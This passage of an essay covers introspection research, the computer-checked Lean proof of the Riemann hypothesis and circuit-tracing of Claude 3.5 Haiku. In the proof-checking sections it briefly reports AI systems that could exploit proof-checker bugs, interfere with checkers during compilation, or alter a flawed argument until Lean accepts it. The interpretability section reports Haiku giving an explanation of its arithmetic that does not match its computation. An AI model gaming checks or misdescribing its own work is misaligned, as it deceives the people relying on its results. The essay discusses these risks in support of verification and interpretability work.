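Either way, the last step is 144 + 720 = 864. The protocol shows that the person used long multiplication and in what order the partial results came, but not which number they multiplied by which. Turing's human computer would have recorded that on paper. Psychologists deal with such gaps by working out in advance which methods a person could use and what each would lead them to say. Here the two methods produce the same intermediate numbers, so only a fuller protocol could show which one the person used.

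Saying thoughts aloud could change them. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, comparing people who talked while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow them down. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Ericsson and Simon attribute this to people choosing more orderly methods, which are easier to put into words. An official who has to justify each step may therefore decide better, but the justification doesn't show how that official would have decided without having to give one.

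An average effect near zero can hide effects on particular tasks. Some experiments have found that talking interferes with recognising faces or solving puzzles that depend on sudden insight. Even when talking doesn't change people's scores, their account of their thinking may be incomplete.

Reports after the event are less reliable, especially when they answer a general question. Someone asked how they solved fifty problems may remember a few, redo one in their head, or describe how such problems should be solved. The last kind of answer needs no memory of the work, and a language model can give it too, describing schoolbook addition after adding two numbers by a very different method. People can also answer leading questions without remembering, so a "yes" to "Did you use this intermediate goal?" is weaker evidence than an account in which the person mentions the goal unprompted. Ericsson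 and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's findings but attribute them to the questions, which asked for information that people had never attended to and so could only infer.

### A hundred choices between homes

Newer evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge in decisions where people weigh several considerations. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In two of them, participants made a hundred choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, each with nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, and participants then had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards everyone reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts.

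The researchers compared these reports with estimates from the choices themselves. In the standard model, a person multiplies each attribute's score by its weight and adds up the results. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.6 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2 will prefer a home that scores 0.5 higher on size even if it scores 0.9 lower on the kitchen, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A program searched for the weights and shortcuts that best accounted for each person's hundred choices. The researchers checked the program on simulated decision-makers whose weights they knew.

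In the remaining two studies, outside observers saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the same weights and shortcuts, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported with estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who reported the right combination of shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

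About half the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Leaving them out lowered the two correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. The reports were also more accurate than the observers' answers, a comparison Nisbett and Wilson had proposed as the test. Decision scientists had expected lower correlations. The 147 who predicted the results of the home studies guessed 0.44 on average. Three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher.

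People were better at reporting what mattered to them than how they had combined those factors. Across the studies, 35% to 47% of people identified the right combination of shortcuts. That is well above the roughly one in six expected from guessing, but most people in every study still got it wrong.

These results are compatible with the stocking study. The questionnaire listed all nine attributes, each of which was a sensible reason for a choice, but had no questions about irrelevant influences such as a home's position on the screen. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

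It is less certain that the participants were observing their own decisions. Someone who has always hated traffic noise can report giving it a large weight without having noticed anything during the task. Morris and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that observers did no better when they resembled the decision-maker demographically. But two people of the same age, race and gender can differ in how much traffic noise bothers them. The participants' advantage over observers shows that people know something private about their choices, but some of it may be knowledge of their own tastes.

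The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in another way, arguing that sceptics misread the stocking case. It claims they confuse the decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing four pairs and choosing one without knowing why the comparison favoured the pair on the right. When the interviewer then asks for a reason, the shopper starts to reason, and a mistake at that point doesn't show that the earlier awareness was faulty.

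This distinction weakens the inference from the stockings to introspection in general. But it offers little to someone who wants to know why the decision turned out as it did, because they are asking about its causes. There is independent evidence that people can observe some intermediate steps. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, cites experiments in which people could report how they rehearsed material in memory and where their attention went as they searched a picture. He adds that psychologists don't yet know whether this ability and the self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson studied belong on one continuum.

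### Why a step may be missing

If people tend to forget the steps behind a choice, an interviewer can ask sooner, or they can think aloud or take notes. These remedies don't help with a step that was never available to consciousness. Someone who recalls a name in an instant can't describe the search, however soon they are asked, and a larger short-term memory wouldn't help if the search doesn't use it. This is close to what Humphreys called essential opacity. Limited resources may still be part of the reason such steps are unavailable, since practice makes a skill faster by taking its steps out of short-term memory.

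A badly posed question can also produce a gap. The shoppers had to say why one pair was the best when all four were the same, so no true answer could mention a difference in quality. Knowing whether position influenced a shopper also requires knowing what the same person would have done with the pairs in a different order, which even a perfect record of their thoughts might not show. A researcher could restore a deterministic machine to its starting configuration, change the order and run it again. Nobody can do this with a shopper, so the experimenters had to compare many people.

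The reason participants missed the photograph swaps is still unclear. Johansson and colleagues consider whether participants never took in the features of the face they chose, forgot them within two seconds, lost them when the second face appeared, or failed to compare the two faces. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations, only some of which involve a failure of memory.

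### Answering for a decision without a trace

Courts and employers ask people for the reasons behind their choices instead of tracing the thinking that produced them. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of unpaid debts can defend the refusal by showing that the debts exist and that the bank's rules make them relevant. This defence doesn't depend on what passed through the officer's short-term memory, but it commits the officer to treating the next applicant with the same debts the same way, unless there is a relevant difference.

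In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people who demand more than this from software are applying a double standard. They argued that human decision-makers are opaque too, yet we accept their explanations in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons without asking about their neurons. Explanations at that level, they argued, should be enough for machines as well. The experiments on stockings and photographs support the premise that people are opaque, since even a sincere official may be guessing plausibly at their own reasons. If officials had to survey the steps behind every decision, as Schliesser requires, many would be unable to do so even for decisions they had made in their own heads.

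Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have replied that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One argument for this is that a stated reason holds someone to account only if somebody can answer for it. The loan officer can answer further questions, apply the reason to the next case and take the blame if it turns out to be a pretext. A program that prints "unpaid debts" does none of this, and the printed reason may have no connection with how the program reached its result unless its designers have built one in. Programs are also easier to test, because engineers can often store a program's inputs and run it again with one of them changed. People can't supply this kind of evidence, so it isn't unfair to ask for it only from programs.

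The standard for people is also higher than the argument suggests. An employer might have a defensible reason for every rejection and still reject applicants from one group more often than equally qualified applicants from other groups. No single explanation would reveal this pattern, but comparing many applications could, just as comparing 52 shoppers revealed the effect of position.

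## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians, much like officials, can justify a conclusion without describing the thoughts that led to it. A published proof leaves out the false starts and gives an argument that other mathematicians can follow. In November 2026 a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Nobody could follow the proof, but within a day other people had confirmed that it was correct.

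In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

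Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note. He had found it with Claude and released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he called the figure a "joke", and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he had let the code grow because he finds big numbers funny, and said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

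### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is an expression built from earlier definitions and theorems. Every expression has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. If p is a proof that the square of any even number is even, and q is a proof that 6 is even, then applying p to 6 and q gives a proof that 6² is even. Before accepting it, Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, confirms that p applied to 6 requires a proof that 6 is even and that q is one. If q were a proof that 8 is even, the kernel would reject the expression. A long proof contains an enormous number of these steps, but checking each one doesn't require knowing what the whole argument is for, just as a reader can check one line of a Turing machine's trace against the machine's table.

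People and AI systems almost always write shorter instructions, such as "simplify both sides", which other parts of Lean expand into such expressions. Those parts are large and may have bugs, but the kernel should reject any faulty expression they build. Coq, the proof assistant in which mxdys proved the value of S(5), works on the same principle.

### Four questions about the code

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that people should ask before they believe that an AI-written Lean proof establishes a theorem. They are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four on 21 November.

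Errors in a formal statement can be easy to miss. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any supposed proof of this version, but it can't detect a misstatement that is true and easy to prove, so someone has to read the statement.

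The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind it. In words, any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 must have real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version lacked the exception for 1 until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the exception, the formal hypothesis would have been false if the arbitrary value had been 0, for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference, but a reader can't tell that from the line.

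According to Artificial Wasteland, the statements of all five theorems that Alpöge's code proves take up nineteen lines, or twenty-four with the list of axioms, which anyone can read in a few minutes. But the name "riemannZeta" refers to a construction elsewhere in Mathlib, and the file used to compare the statements contains 51,692 definitions and theorems. Reading twenty lines is enough only because experts have already checked the library they depend on. Newer subjects lack this advantage. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

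Compiling the code takes a lot of memory and time. When Anthropic used Claude to produce a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He declined to endorse the proof until it had compiled on a machine the company lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Chinese-language article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that Alpöge's code took 21 hours to compile on a high-end rented machine. By the next day dozens of people had reported that it compiled and that they had all obtained the same file of fully expanded proofs.

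Lean code can compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer could redefine the zeta function or add an axiom, and still name the resulting theorem "riemannHypothesis". To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's usual three.

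This check would catch a more ordinary failure too. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code in around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the written argument. When an AI system translates a flawed written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, while the written proof stays flawed. Alpöge's release avoids this problem by having no written proof, but the problem will return with every explanation that people now write, and readers can't assume that an explanation is correct just because the code is.

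### Three minutes or twelve years

People ran several independently written checkers on the proof, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland published the results as they came in. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of the expanded proof as 61.6 gigabytes, with 1,468,418 declarations (Lean's term for definitions and theorems) in 175,187 modules. One checker, con-leche, accepted all of it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 7,500 declarations a second. Another, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads.

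A person who spent five seconds on each of the 17 million lines would need about 23,600 hours, or nearly twelve years at eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Five seconds is hardly enough to read a line of Lean, let alone understand it. The person would also have read only the short instructions, not the 61.6 gigabytes that the checkers processed.

Checking was much faster than compiling because a compiler has to work out the full expressions from the instructions, while a checker only goes through expressions that already exist. Storing the expressions took a lot of space, but it let others check the proof without repeating 21 hours of work. The stored proof was also safer to check because it is only data, while code written by an AI system could in theory delete files or interfere with the checker during compilation.

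A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five modules because they exceeded its default limit on the number of steps, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean at the time couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses, so Sutherland used a newer version. Neither checker had found a mistake. When a checker runs out of time or meets a case it can't handle, the result is "unknown" rather than a wrong answer, as with the deciders for busy beaver machines.

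### When checkers accept a false proof

In July 2026 two checkers, Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, wrongly accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. De Moura (2026) explains why in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define a kind of object in terms of itself, such as a tree made of a value and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler form before checking it, and in some cases the rewriting dropped part of the original, which was then never checked. An ill-formed expression in that part could be used to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The old version of nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let this particular expression through.

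Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, concluded that independent checkers still help, because a false proof had to exploit two different bugs at once. He also concluded that people have to keep the checkers up to date.

Lawrence Paulson, a veteran developer of proof assistants, was less impressed. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it doesn't work either. He prefers a design that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which only the kernel's own code can create a theorem. The kernel checks each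 step as the proof is built and can then discard that step.

Milner's design saves memory, but anyone who doubts the result has to rebuild the whole proof using the software they have doubts about. That may be a small inconvenience for a program's author, but storing the proof justified the use of 61.6 gigabytes because strangers wanted to check 17 million lines from a company with a stake in the result.

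The Collatz case was part of a brief surge of bug discoveries, as AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, also worries that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug in the checker instead. He had not seen one do this unless someone had told it to. But readers wouldn't notice it in a proof that nobody could read, so the checker had to be reliable.

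Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness, which shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is itself inconsistent. This rules out flaws in Lean's logic and programming mistakes like the one in July, but not mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second version, con-ron, written in the programming language Rust. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

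This checking is partly circular. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude had also helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would be a reason for concern if all the evidence came from con-leche. But another programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda, and other people contributed further checkers in different languages, so a false proof would go undetected only if every checker accepted it.

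### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began trying to shorten the proof almost at once. Jay reports that in a project called rh-trim, they looked for code that the final theorems never use, but could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

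On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a version that he, some colleagues and Claude had rewritten instead of trimmed. It comes in two editions:

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 million | about 300,000 | about 76,000 |
| Reading time at five seconds a line | nearly 12 years | about 10 weeks | about 13 days |

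The reading times assume eight-hour days and five-day weeks. The compact edition compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already installed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms the length of both editions and reports that six kernels accepted the compact one. Sutherland checked both editions. The text of the five statements is the same as before, but the new version uses a different release of Mathlib. Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that every underlying definition still means the same thing.

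So most of the original's length had nothing to do with the difficulty of the theorem. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this estimate is only as reliable as Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages, on which it is based. The readable edition takes four times as long to read as the compact one because it includes guidance for human readers and has a clearer structure, so it is a better starting point for someone who wants to understand the proof.

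### How far anyone can explain it

Three days after the certification, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Others have since explained part of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps.

The proof begins with an upper limit on certain weighted sums over prime numbers. The limit holds at every point of long stretches of the number line, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would conflict with this limit, so none exists. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros are symmetric about real part ½, so a zero with real part 0.3 would imply another with real part 0.7. Ruling out real parts above ½ therefore also rules out those below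 it, so all these zeros have real part ½.

This outline leaves out nearly all the difficulty, which lies in proving the upper limit. For sums up to a number x, the proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another, and several other advanced tools of modern number theory. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit of this kind. But it only reduces the proof of that limit to thirteen further hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those.

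*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists other attempts up to 30 November, including a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states which steps it takes on trust. Checking the proof had taken one day. Ten days after its release, mathematicians could explain why the upper limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but these guides didn't yet contain a complete readable argument for the limit.

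### An older argument about unreadable proofs

Mathematicians had faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to well over a thousand configurations and used a computer to check them, which was too much work to do by hand.

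The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He held that a proof must be convincing, expressible in formal logic, and surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and take it in as a whole. The four-colour proof had a gap that was filled by the result of an experiment, the running of a computer. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof". Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reported a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a proof too long and complex for any mathematician to understand except in the most general terms. He asked whether people would have enough faith in computers to believe it.

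Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A proof that a student can't follow is still a proof, so one that professional mathematicians can't follow should count as a proof too. They may reasonably criticize it for being hard to follow, but that is no reason to deny that it is a proof.

The Riemann proof supports Teller on this point. If a proof had to be surveyable, Alpöge's code might have become one between 20 and 25 November, when Sernau's group shortened it, although its correctness had not changed. Tymoczko was right, however, that belief in such a theorem rests partly on evidence about machines. That evidence has become much better since 1976. Readers had to trust Appel and Haken's program, which was written for a single problem. A kernel checks proofs in every branch of mathematics, so people have many more chances to discover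 its mistakes, and anyone can compare its results with those of other checkers. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, which removed most of the doubts about the original program.

Reading a proof also provides fallible evidence that it is correct. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and reviewers worked on it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair the gap.

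### Whether it counts as a proof

The dispute has started again in Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof in the full sense has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight into why the theorem is true. They argue that proofs have a special standing because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can always check a proof alone.

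De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge a difficulty for their view. Written proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but on the standard account they still establish their results because someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. On that account, Alpöge released the complete formal proof that usually exists only in principle. De Toffoli and Duede respond that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

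Their argument from independence is weaker than it looks. With Sutherland's files and about 50 gigabytes of memory, anyone can run con-leche on the proof without having to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. They still have to trust their computer and the people who wrote the checker, but a mathematician reading a paper usually trusts other people too, because the paper cites results that the mathematician has never checked.

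A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the proof into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

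De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about insight. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost as long as Alpöge's and just as unreadable, but nobody calls that theorem a mystery, because the code follows a simplified version of an argument that Wiles published in 129 pages. The Riemann hypothesis had no such readable argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certify that the proof is correct, but they end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain its ideas.

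The two sides therefore agree about the code and disagree mainly about whether to call it a proof. The Lean proof is enough for someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another theorem, and refusing to call it a proof would suggest a doubt that the checks have removed. A certificate that the hypothesis is true is of little use to someone who wants to adapt the proof's methods to another problem, but the code has some value even for that. By the end of November the company Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension so far assumes three published theorems.

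What mathematicians call a proof still affects who gets the credit. In his summer 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians put too much weight on being the first to prove something. McBurnett quotes him as calling for more emphasis on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results, refereeing them and eventually finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao ranked the Riemann proof last of three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well digested they were. AI systems can help with digestion, as they have with most of the guides so far, but Tao calls their record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because they tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.

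## Tracing one answer through a language model

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long to read, but every line uses terms that somebody has defined. A language model's computation is also very long, and nobody defined its parts, because training produced them by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicted text well. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers do.

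### Forty-four centuries for one token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes numbers through a series of layers and multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, or parameters. An ordinary model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second would need about 4,400 years to work through a single token without stopping, or about 13,300 years working eight hours a day.

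Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) discusses a strict standard of transparency called simulatability, which a model meets if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but 4,400 years is unreasonable by any standard. He also notes that a large model doesn't always need much calculation. A balanced decision tree with a million possible outcomes reaches any one of them through about twenty yes-or-no questions. Some language models save work in a similar way. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which reduces the time to 190 years.

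Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and a list of any random choices can replay the run and save every result. At two bytes each, 140 billion results take up 280 gigabytes, about four and a half times as much as the expanded Riemann proof. A program could also check every result, but this would establish only that the computer had multiplied and added correctly. Someone reading the file still wouldn't know what a given number, such as 3.1, represented.

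### From neurons to features

Most of a model's weights belong to artificial neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and produces one number, its activation. A list of activations is hard to read because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

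In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way around this problem in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024.

The researchers trained a second network, whose units are called features, to imitate the output of Haiku's neurons. Training penalised this network for differing from the neurons' output and for having many features active at once. The second penalty favours features that respond to something specific. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which only 235 were active on an average token. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher reads passages that activate it and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

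Substituting the features for the neurons produces a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a smaller, 18-layer model, and it chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. These cases were fairly hard because the researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. In Haiku, the normalised error between the features' output and the neurons' output was 21.7%.

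### Building and pruning a graph

To study a particular prompt, the researchers measure how far the copy departs from the original model at each layer and token, and add the difference to the copy. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of these corrections.

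A program draws an attribution graph from this copy. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, called error nodes. An edge shows how much one node contributes to another, calculated as the first node's activation multiplied by the weight between them. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a later feature. If another feature contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.3, the later feature receives 3.5 in all. A reader can trace the 2 and the 1.2 further back, but not the 0.3, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

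Ten tokens with 235 active features each make 2,350 features and almost 2.8 million pairs of them. Not every pair has an edge, but Ameisen and colleagues report graphs with millions of edges even for short prompts. A pruning program therefore estimates how strongly each node influences the output along all its paths, and removes the weakest nodes. For one prompt, which asked the smaller model to complete an acronym, different settings gave these results:

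| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from other nodes still in the graph. The rest comes from error nodes or from nodes the program has removed.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then group related features by hand. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can count as one if only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. None of the automated methods the researchers tried could handle all the groupings they needed.

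### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

The graph contains the two-step route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates a group of features labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features together activate "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" the most likely next word. The graph also contains a shortcut, in which some "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly.

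This account describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They reran the prompt, suppressing one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other states' capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku ended the sentence with something other than a capital.

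They also tried to make Haiku answer with a city they had chosen. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the features for those places more strongly.

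The swap returned Haiku to the same moment with one thing changed, which the stocking researchers could not do with a shopper. The result shows that the "Texas" step can determine the answer, but how much the shortcut contributed to the original "Austin" is less clear.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 using several routes at once. On one route, features respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, these routes point to 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

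When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. Haiku's explanation is plausible but doesn't describe how it computed the answer, and people's explanations of their own choices often have the same flaw.

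The network can't recognise a sum in one step, so it first needs features that respond to particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for these two pairs are made of the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first two totals pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

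The same feature also appears outside arithmetic problems, so the explanation of a single sum covers part of a very different run. In that run, a text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again requires adding a 9 and a 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

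Tests on the original sum gave less tidy results. With the features for "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, as if they were 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91.

Two-digit addition has so few possible inputs that the researchers could run all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot when each feature was active. The plots showed that they had mislabeled some features. For example, after reading text examples, they had labeled the feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody can run every input for a feature about, say, harmful requests, so similar mistakes there may go unnoticed.

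### What the graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. A trained person could often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing required more time. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words.

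A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of its quality. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports experiments in which people tried to predict a model's outputs using five kinds of explanation. Only two kinds clearly helped, each in one kind of test, and people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it would help them. The models and methods were much simpler than Anthropic's, but the finding is a reason to rely more on the interventions than on the researchers' sense that they understand.

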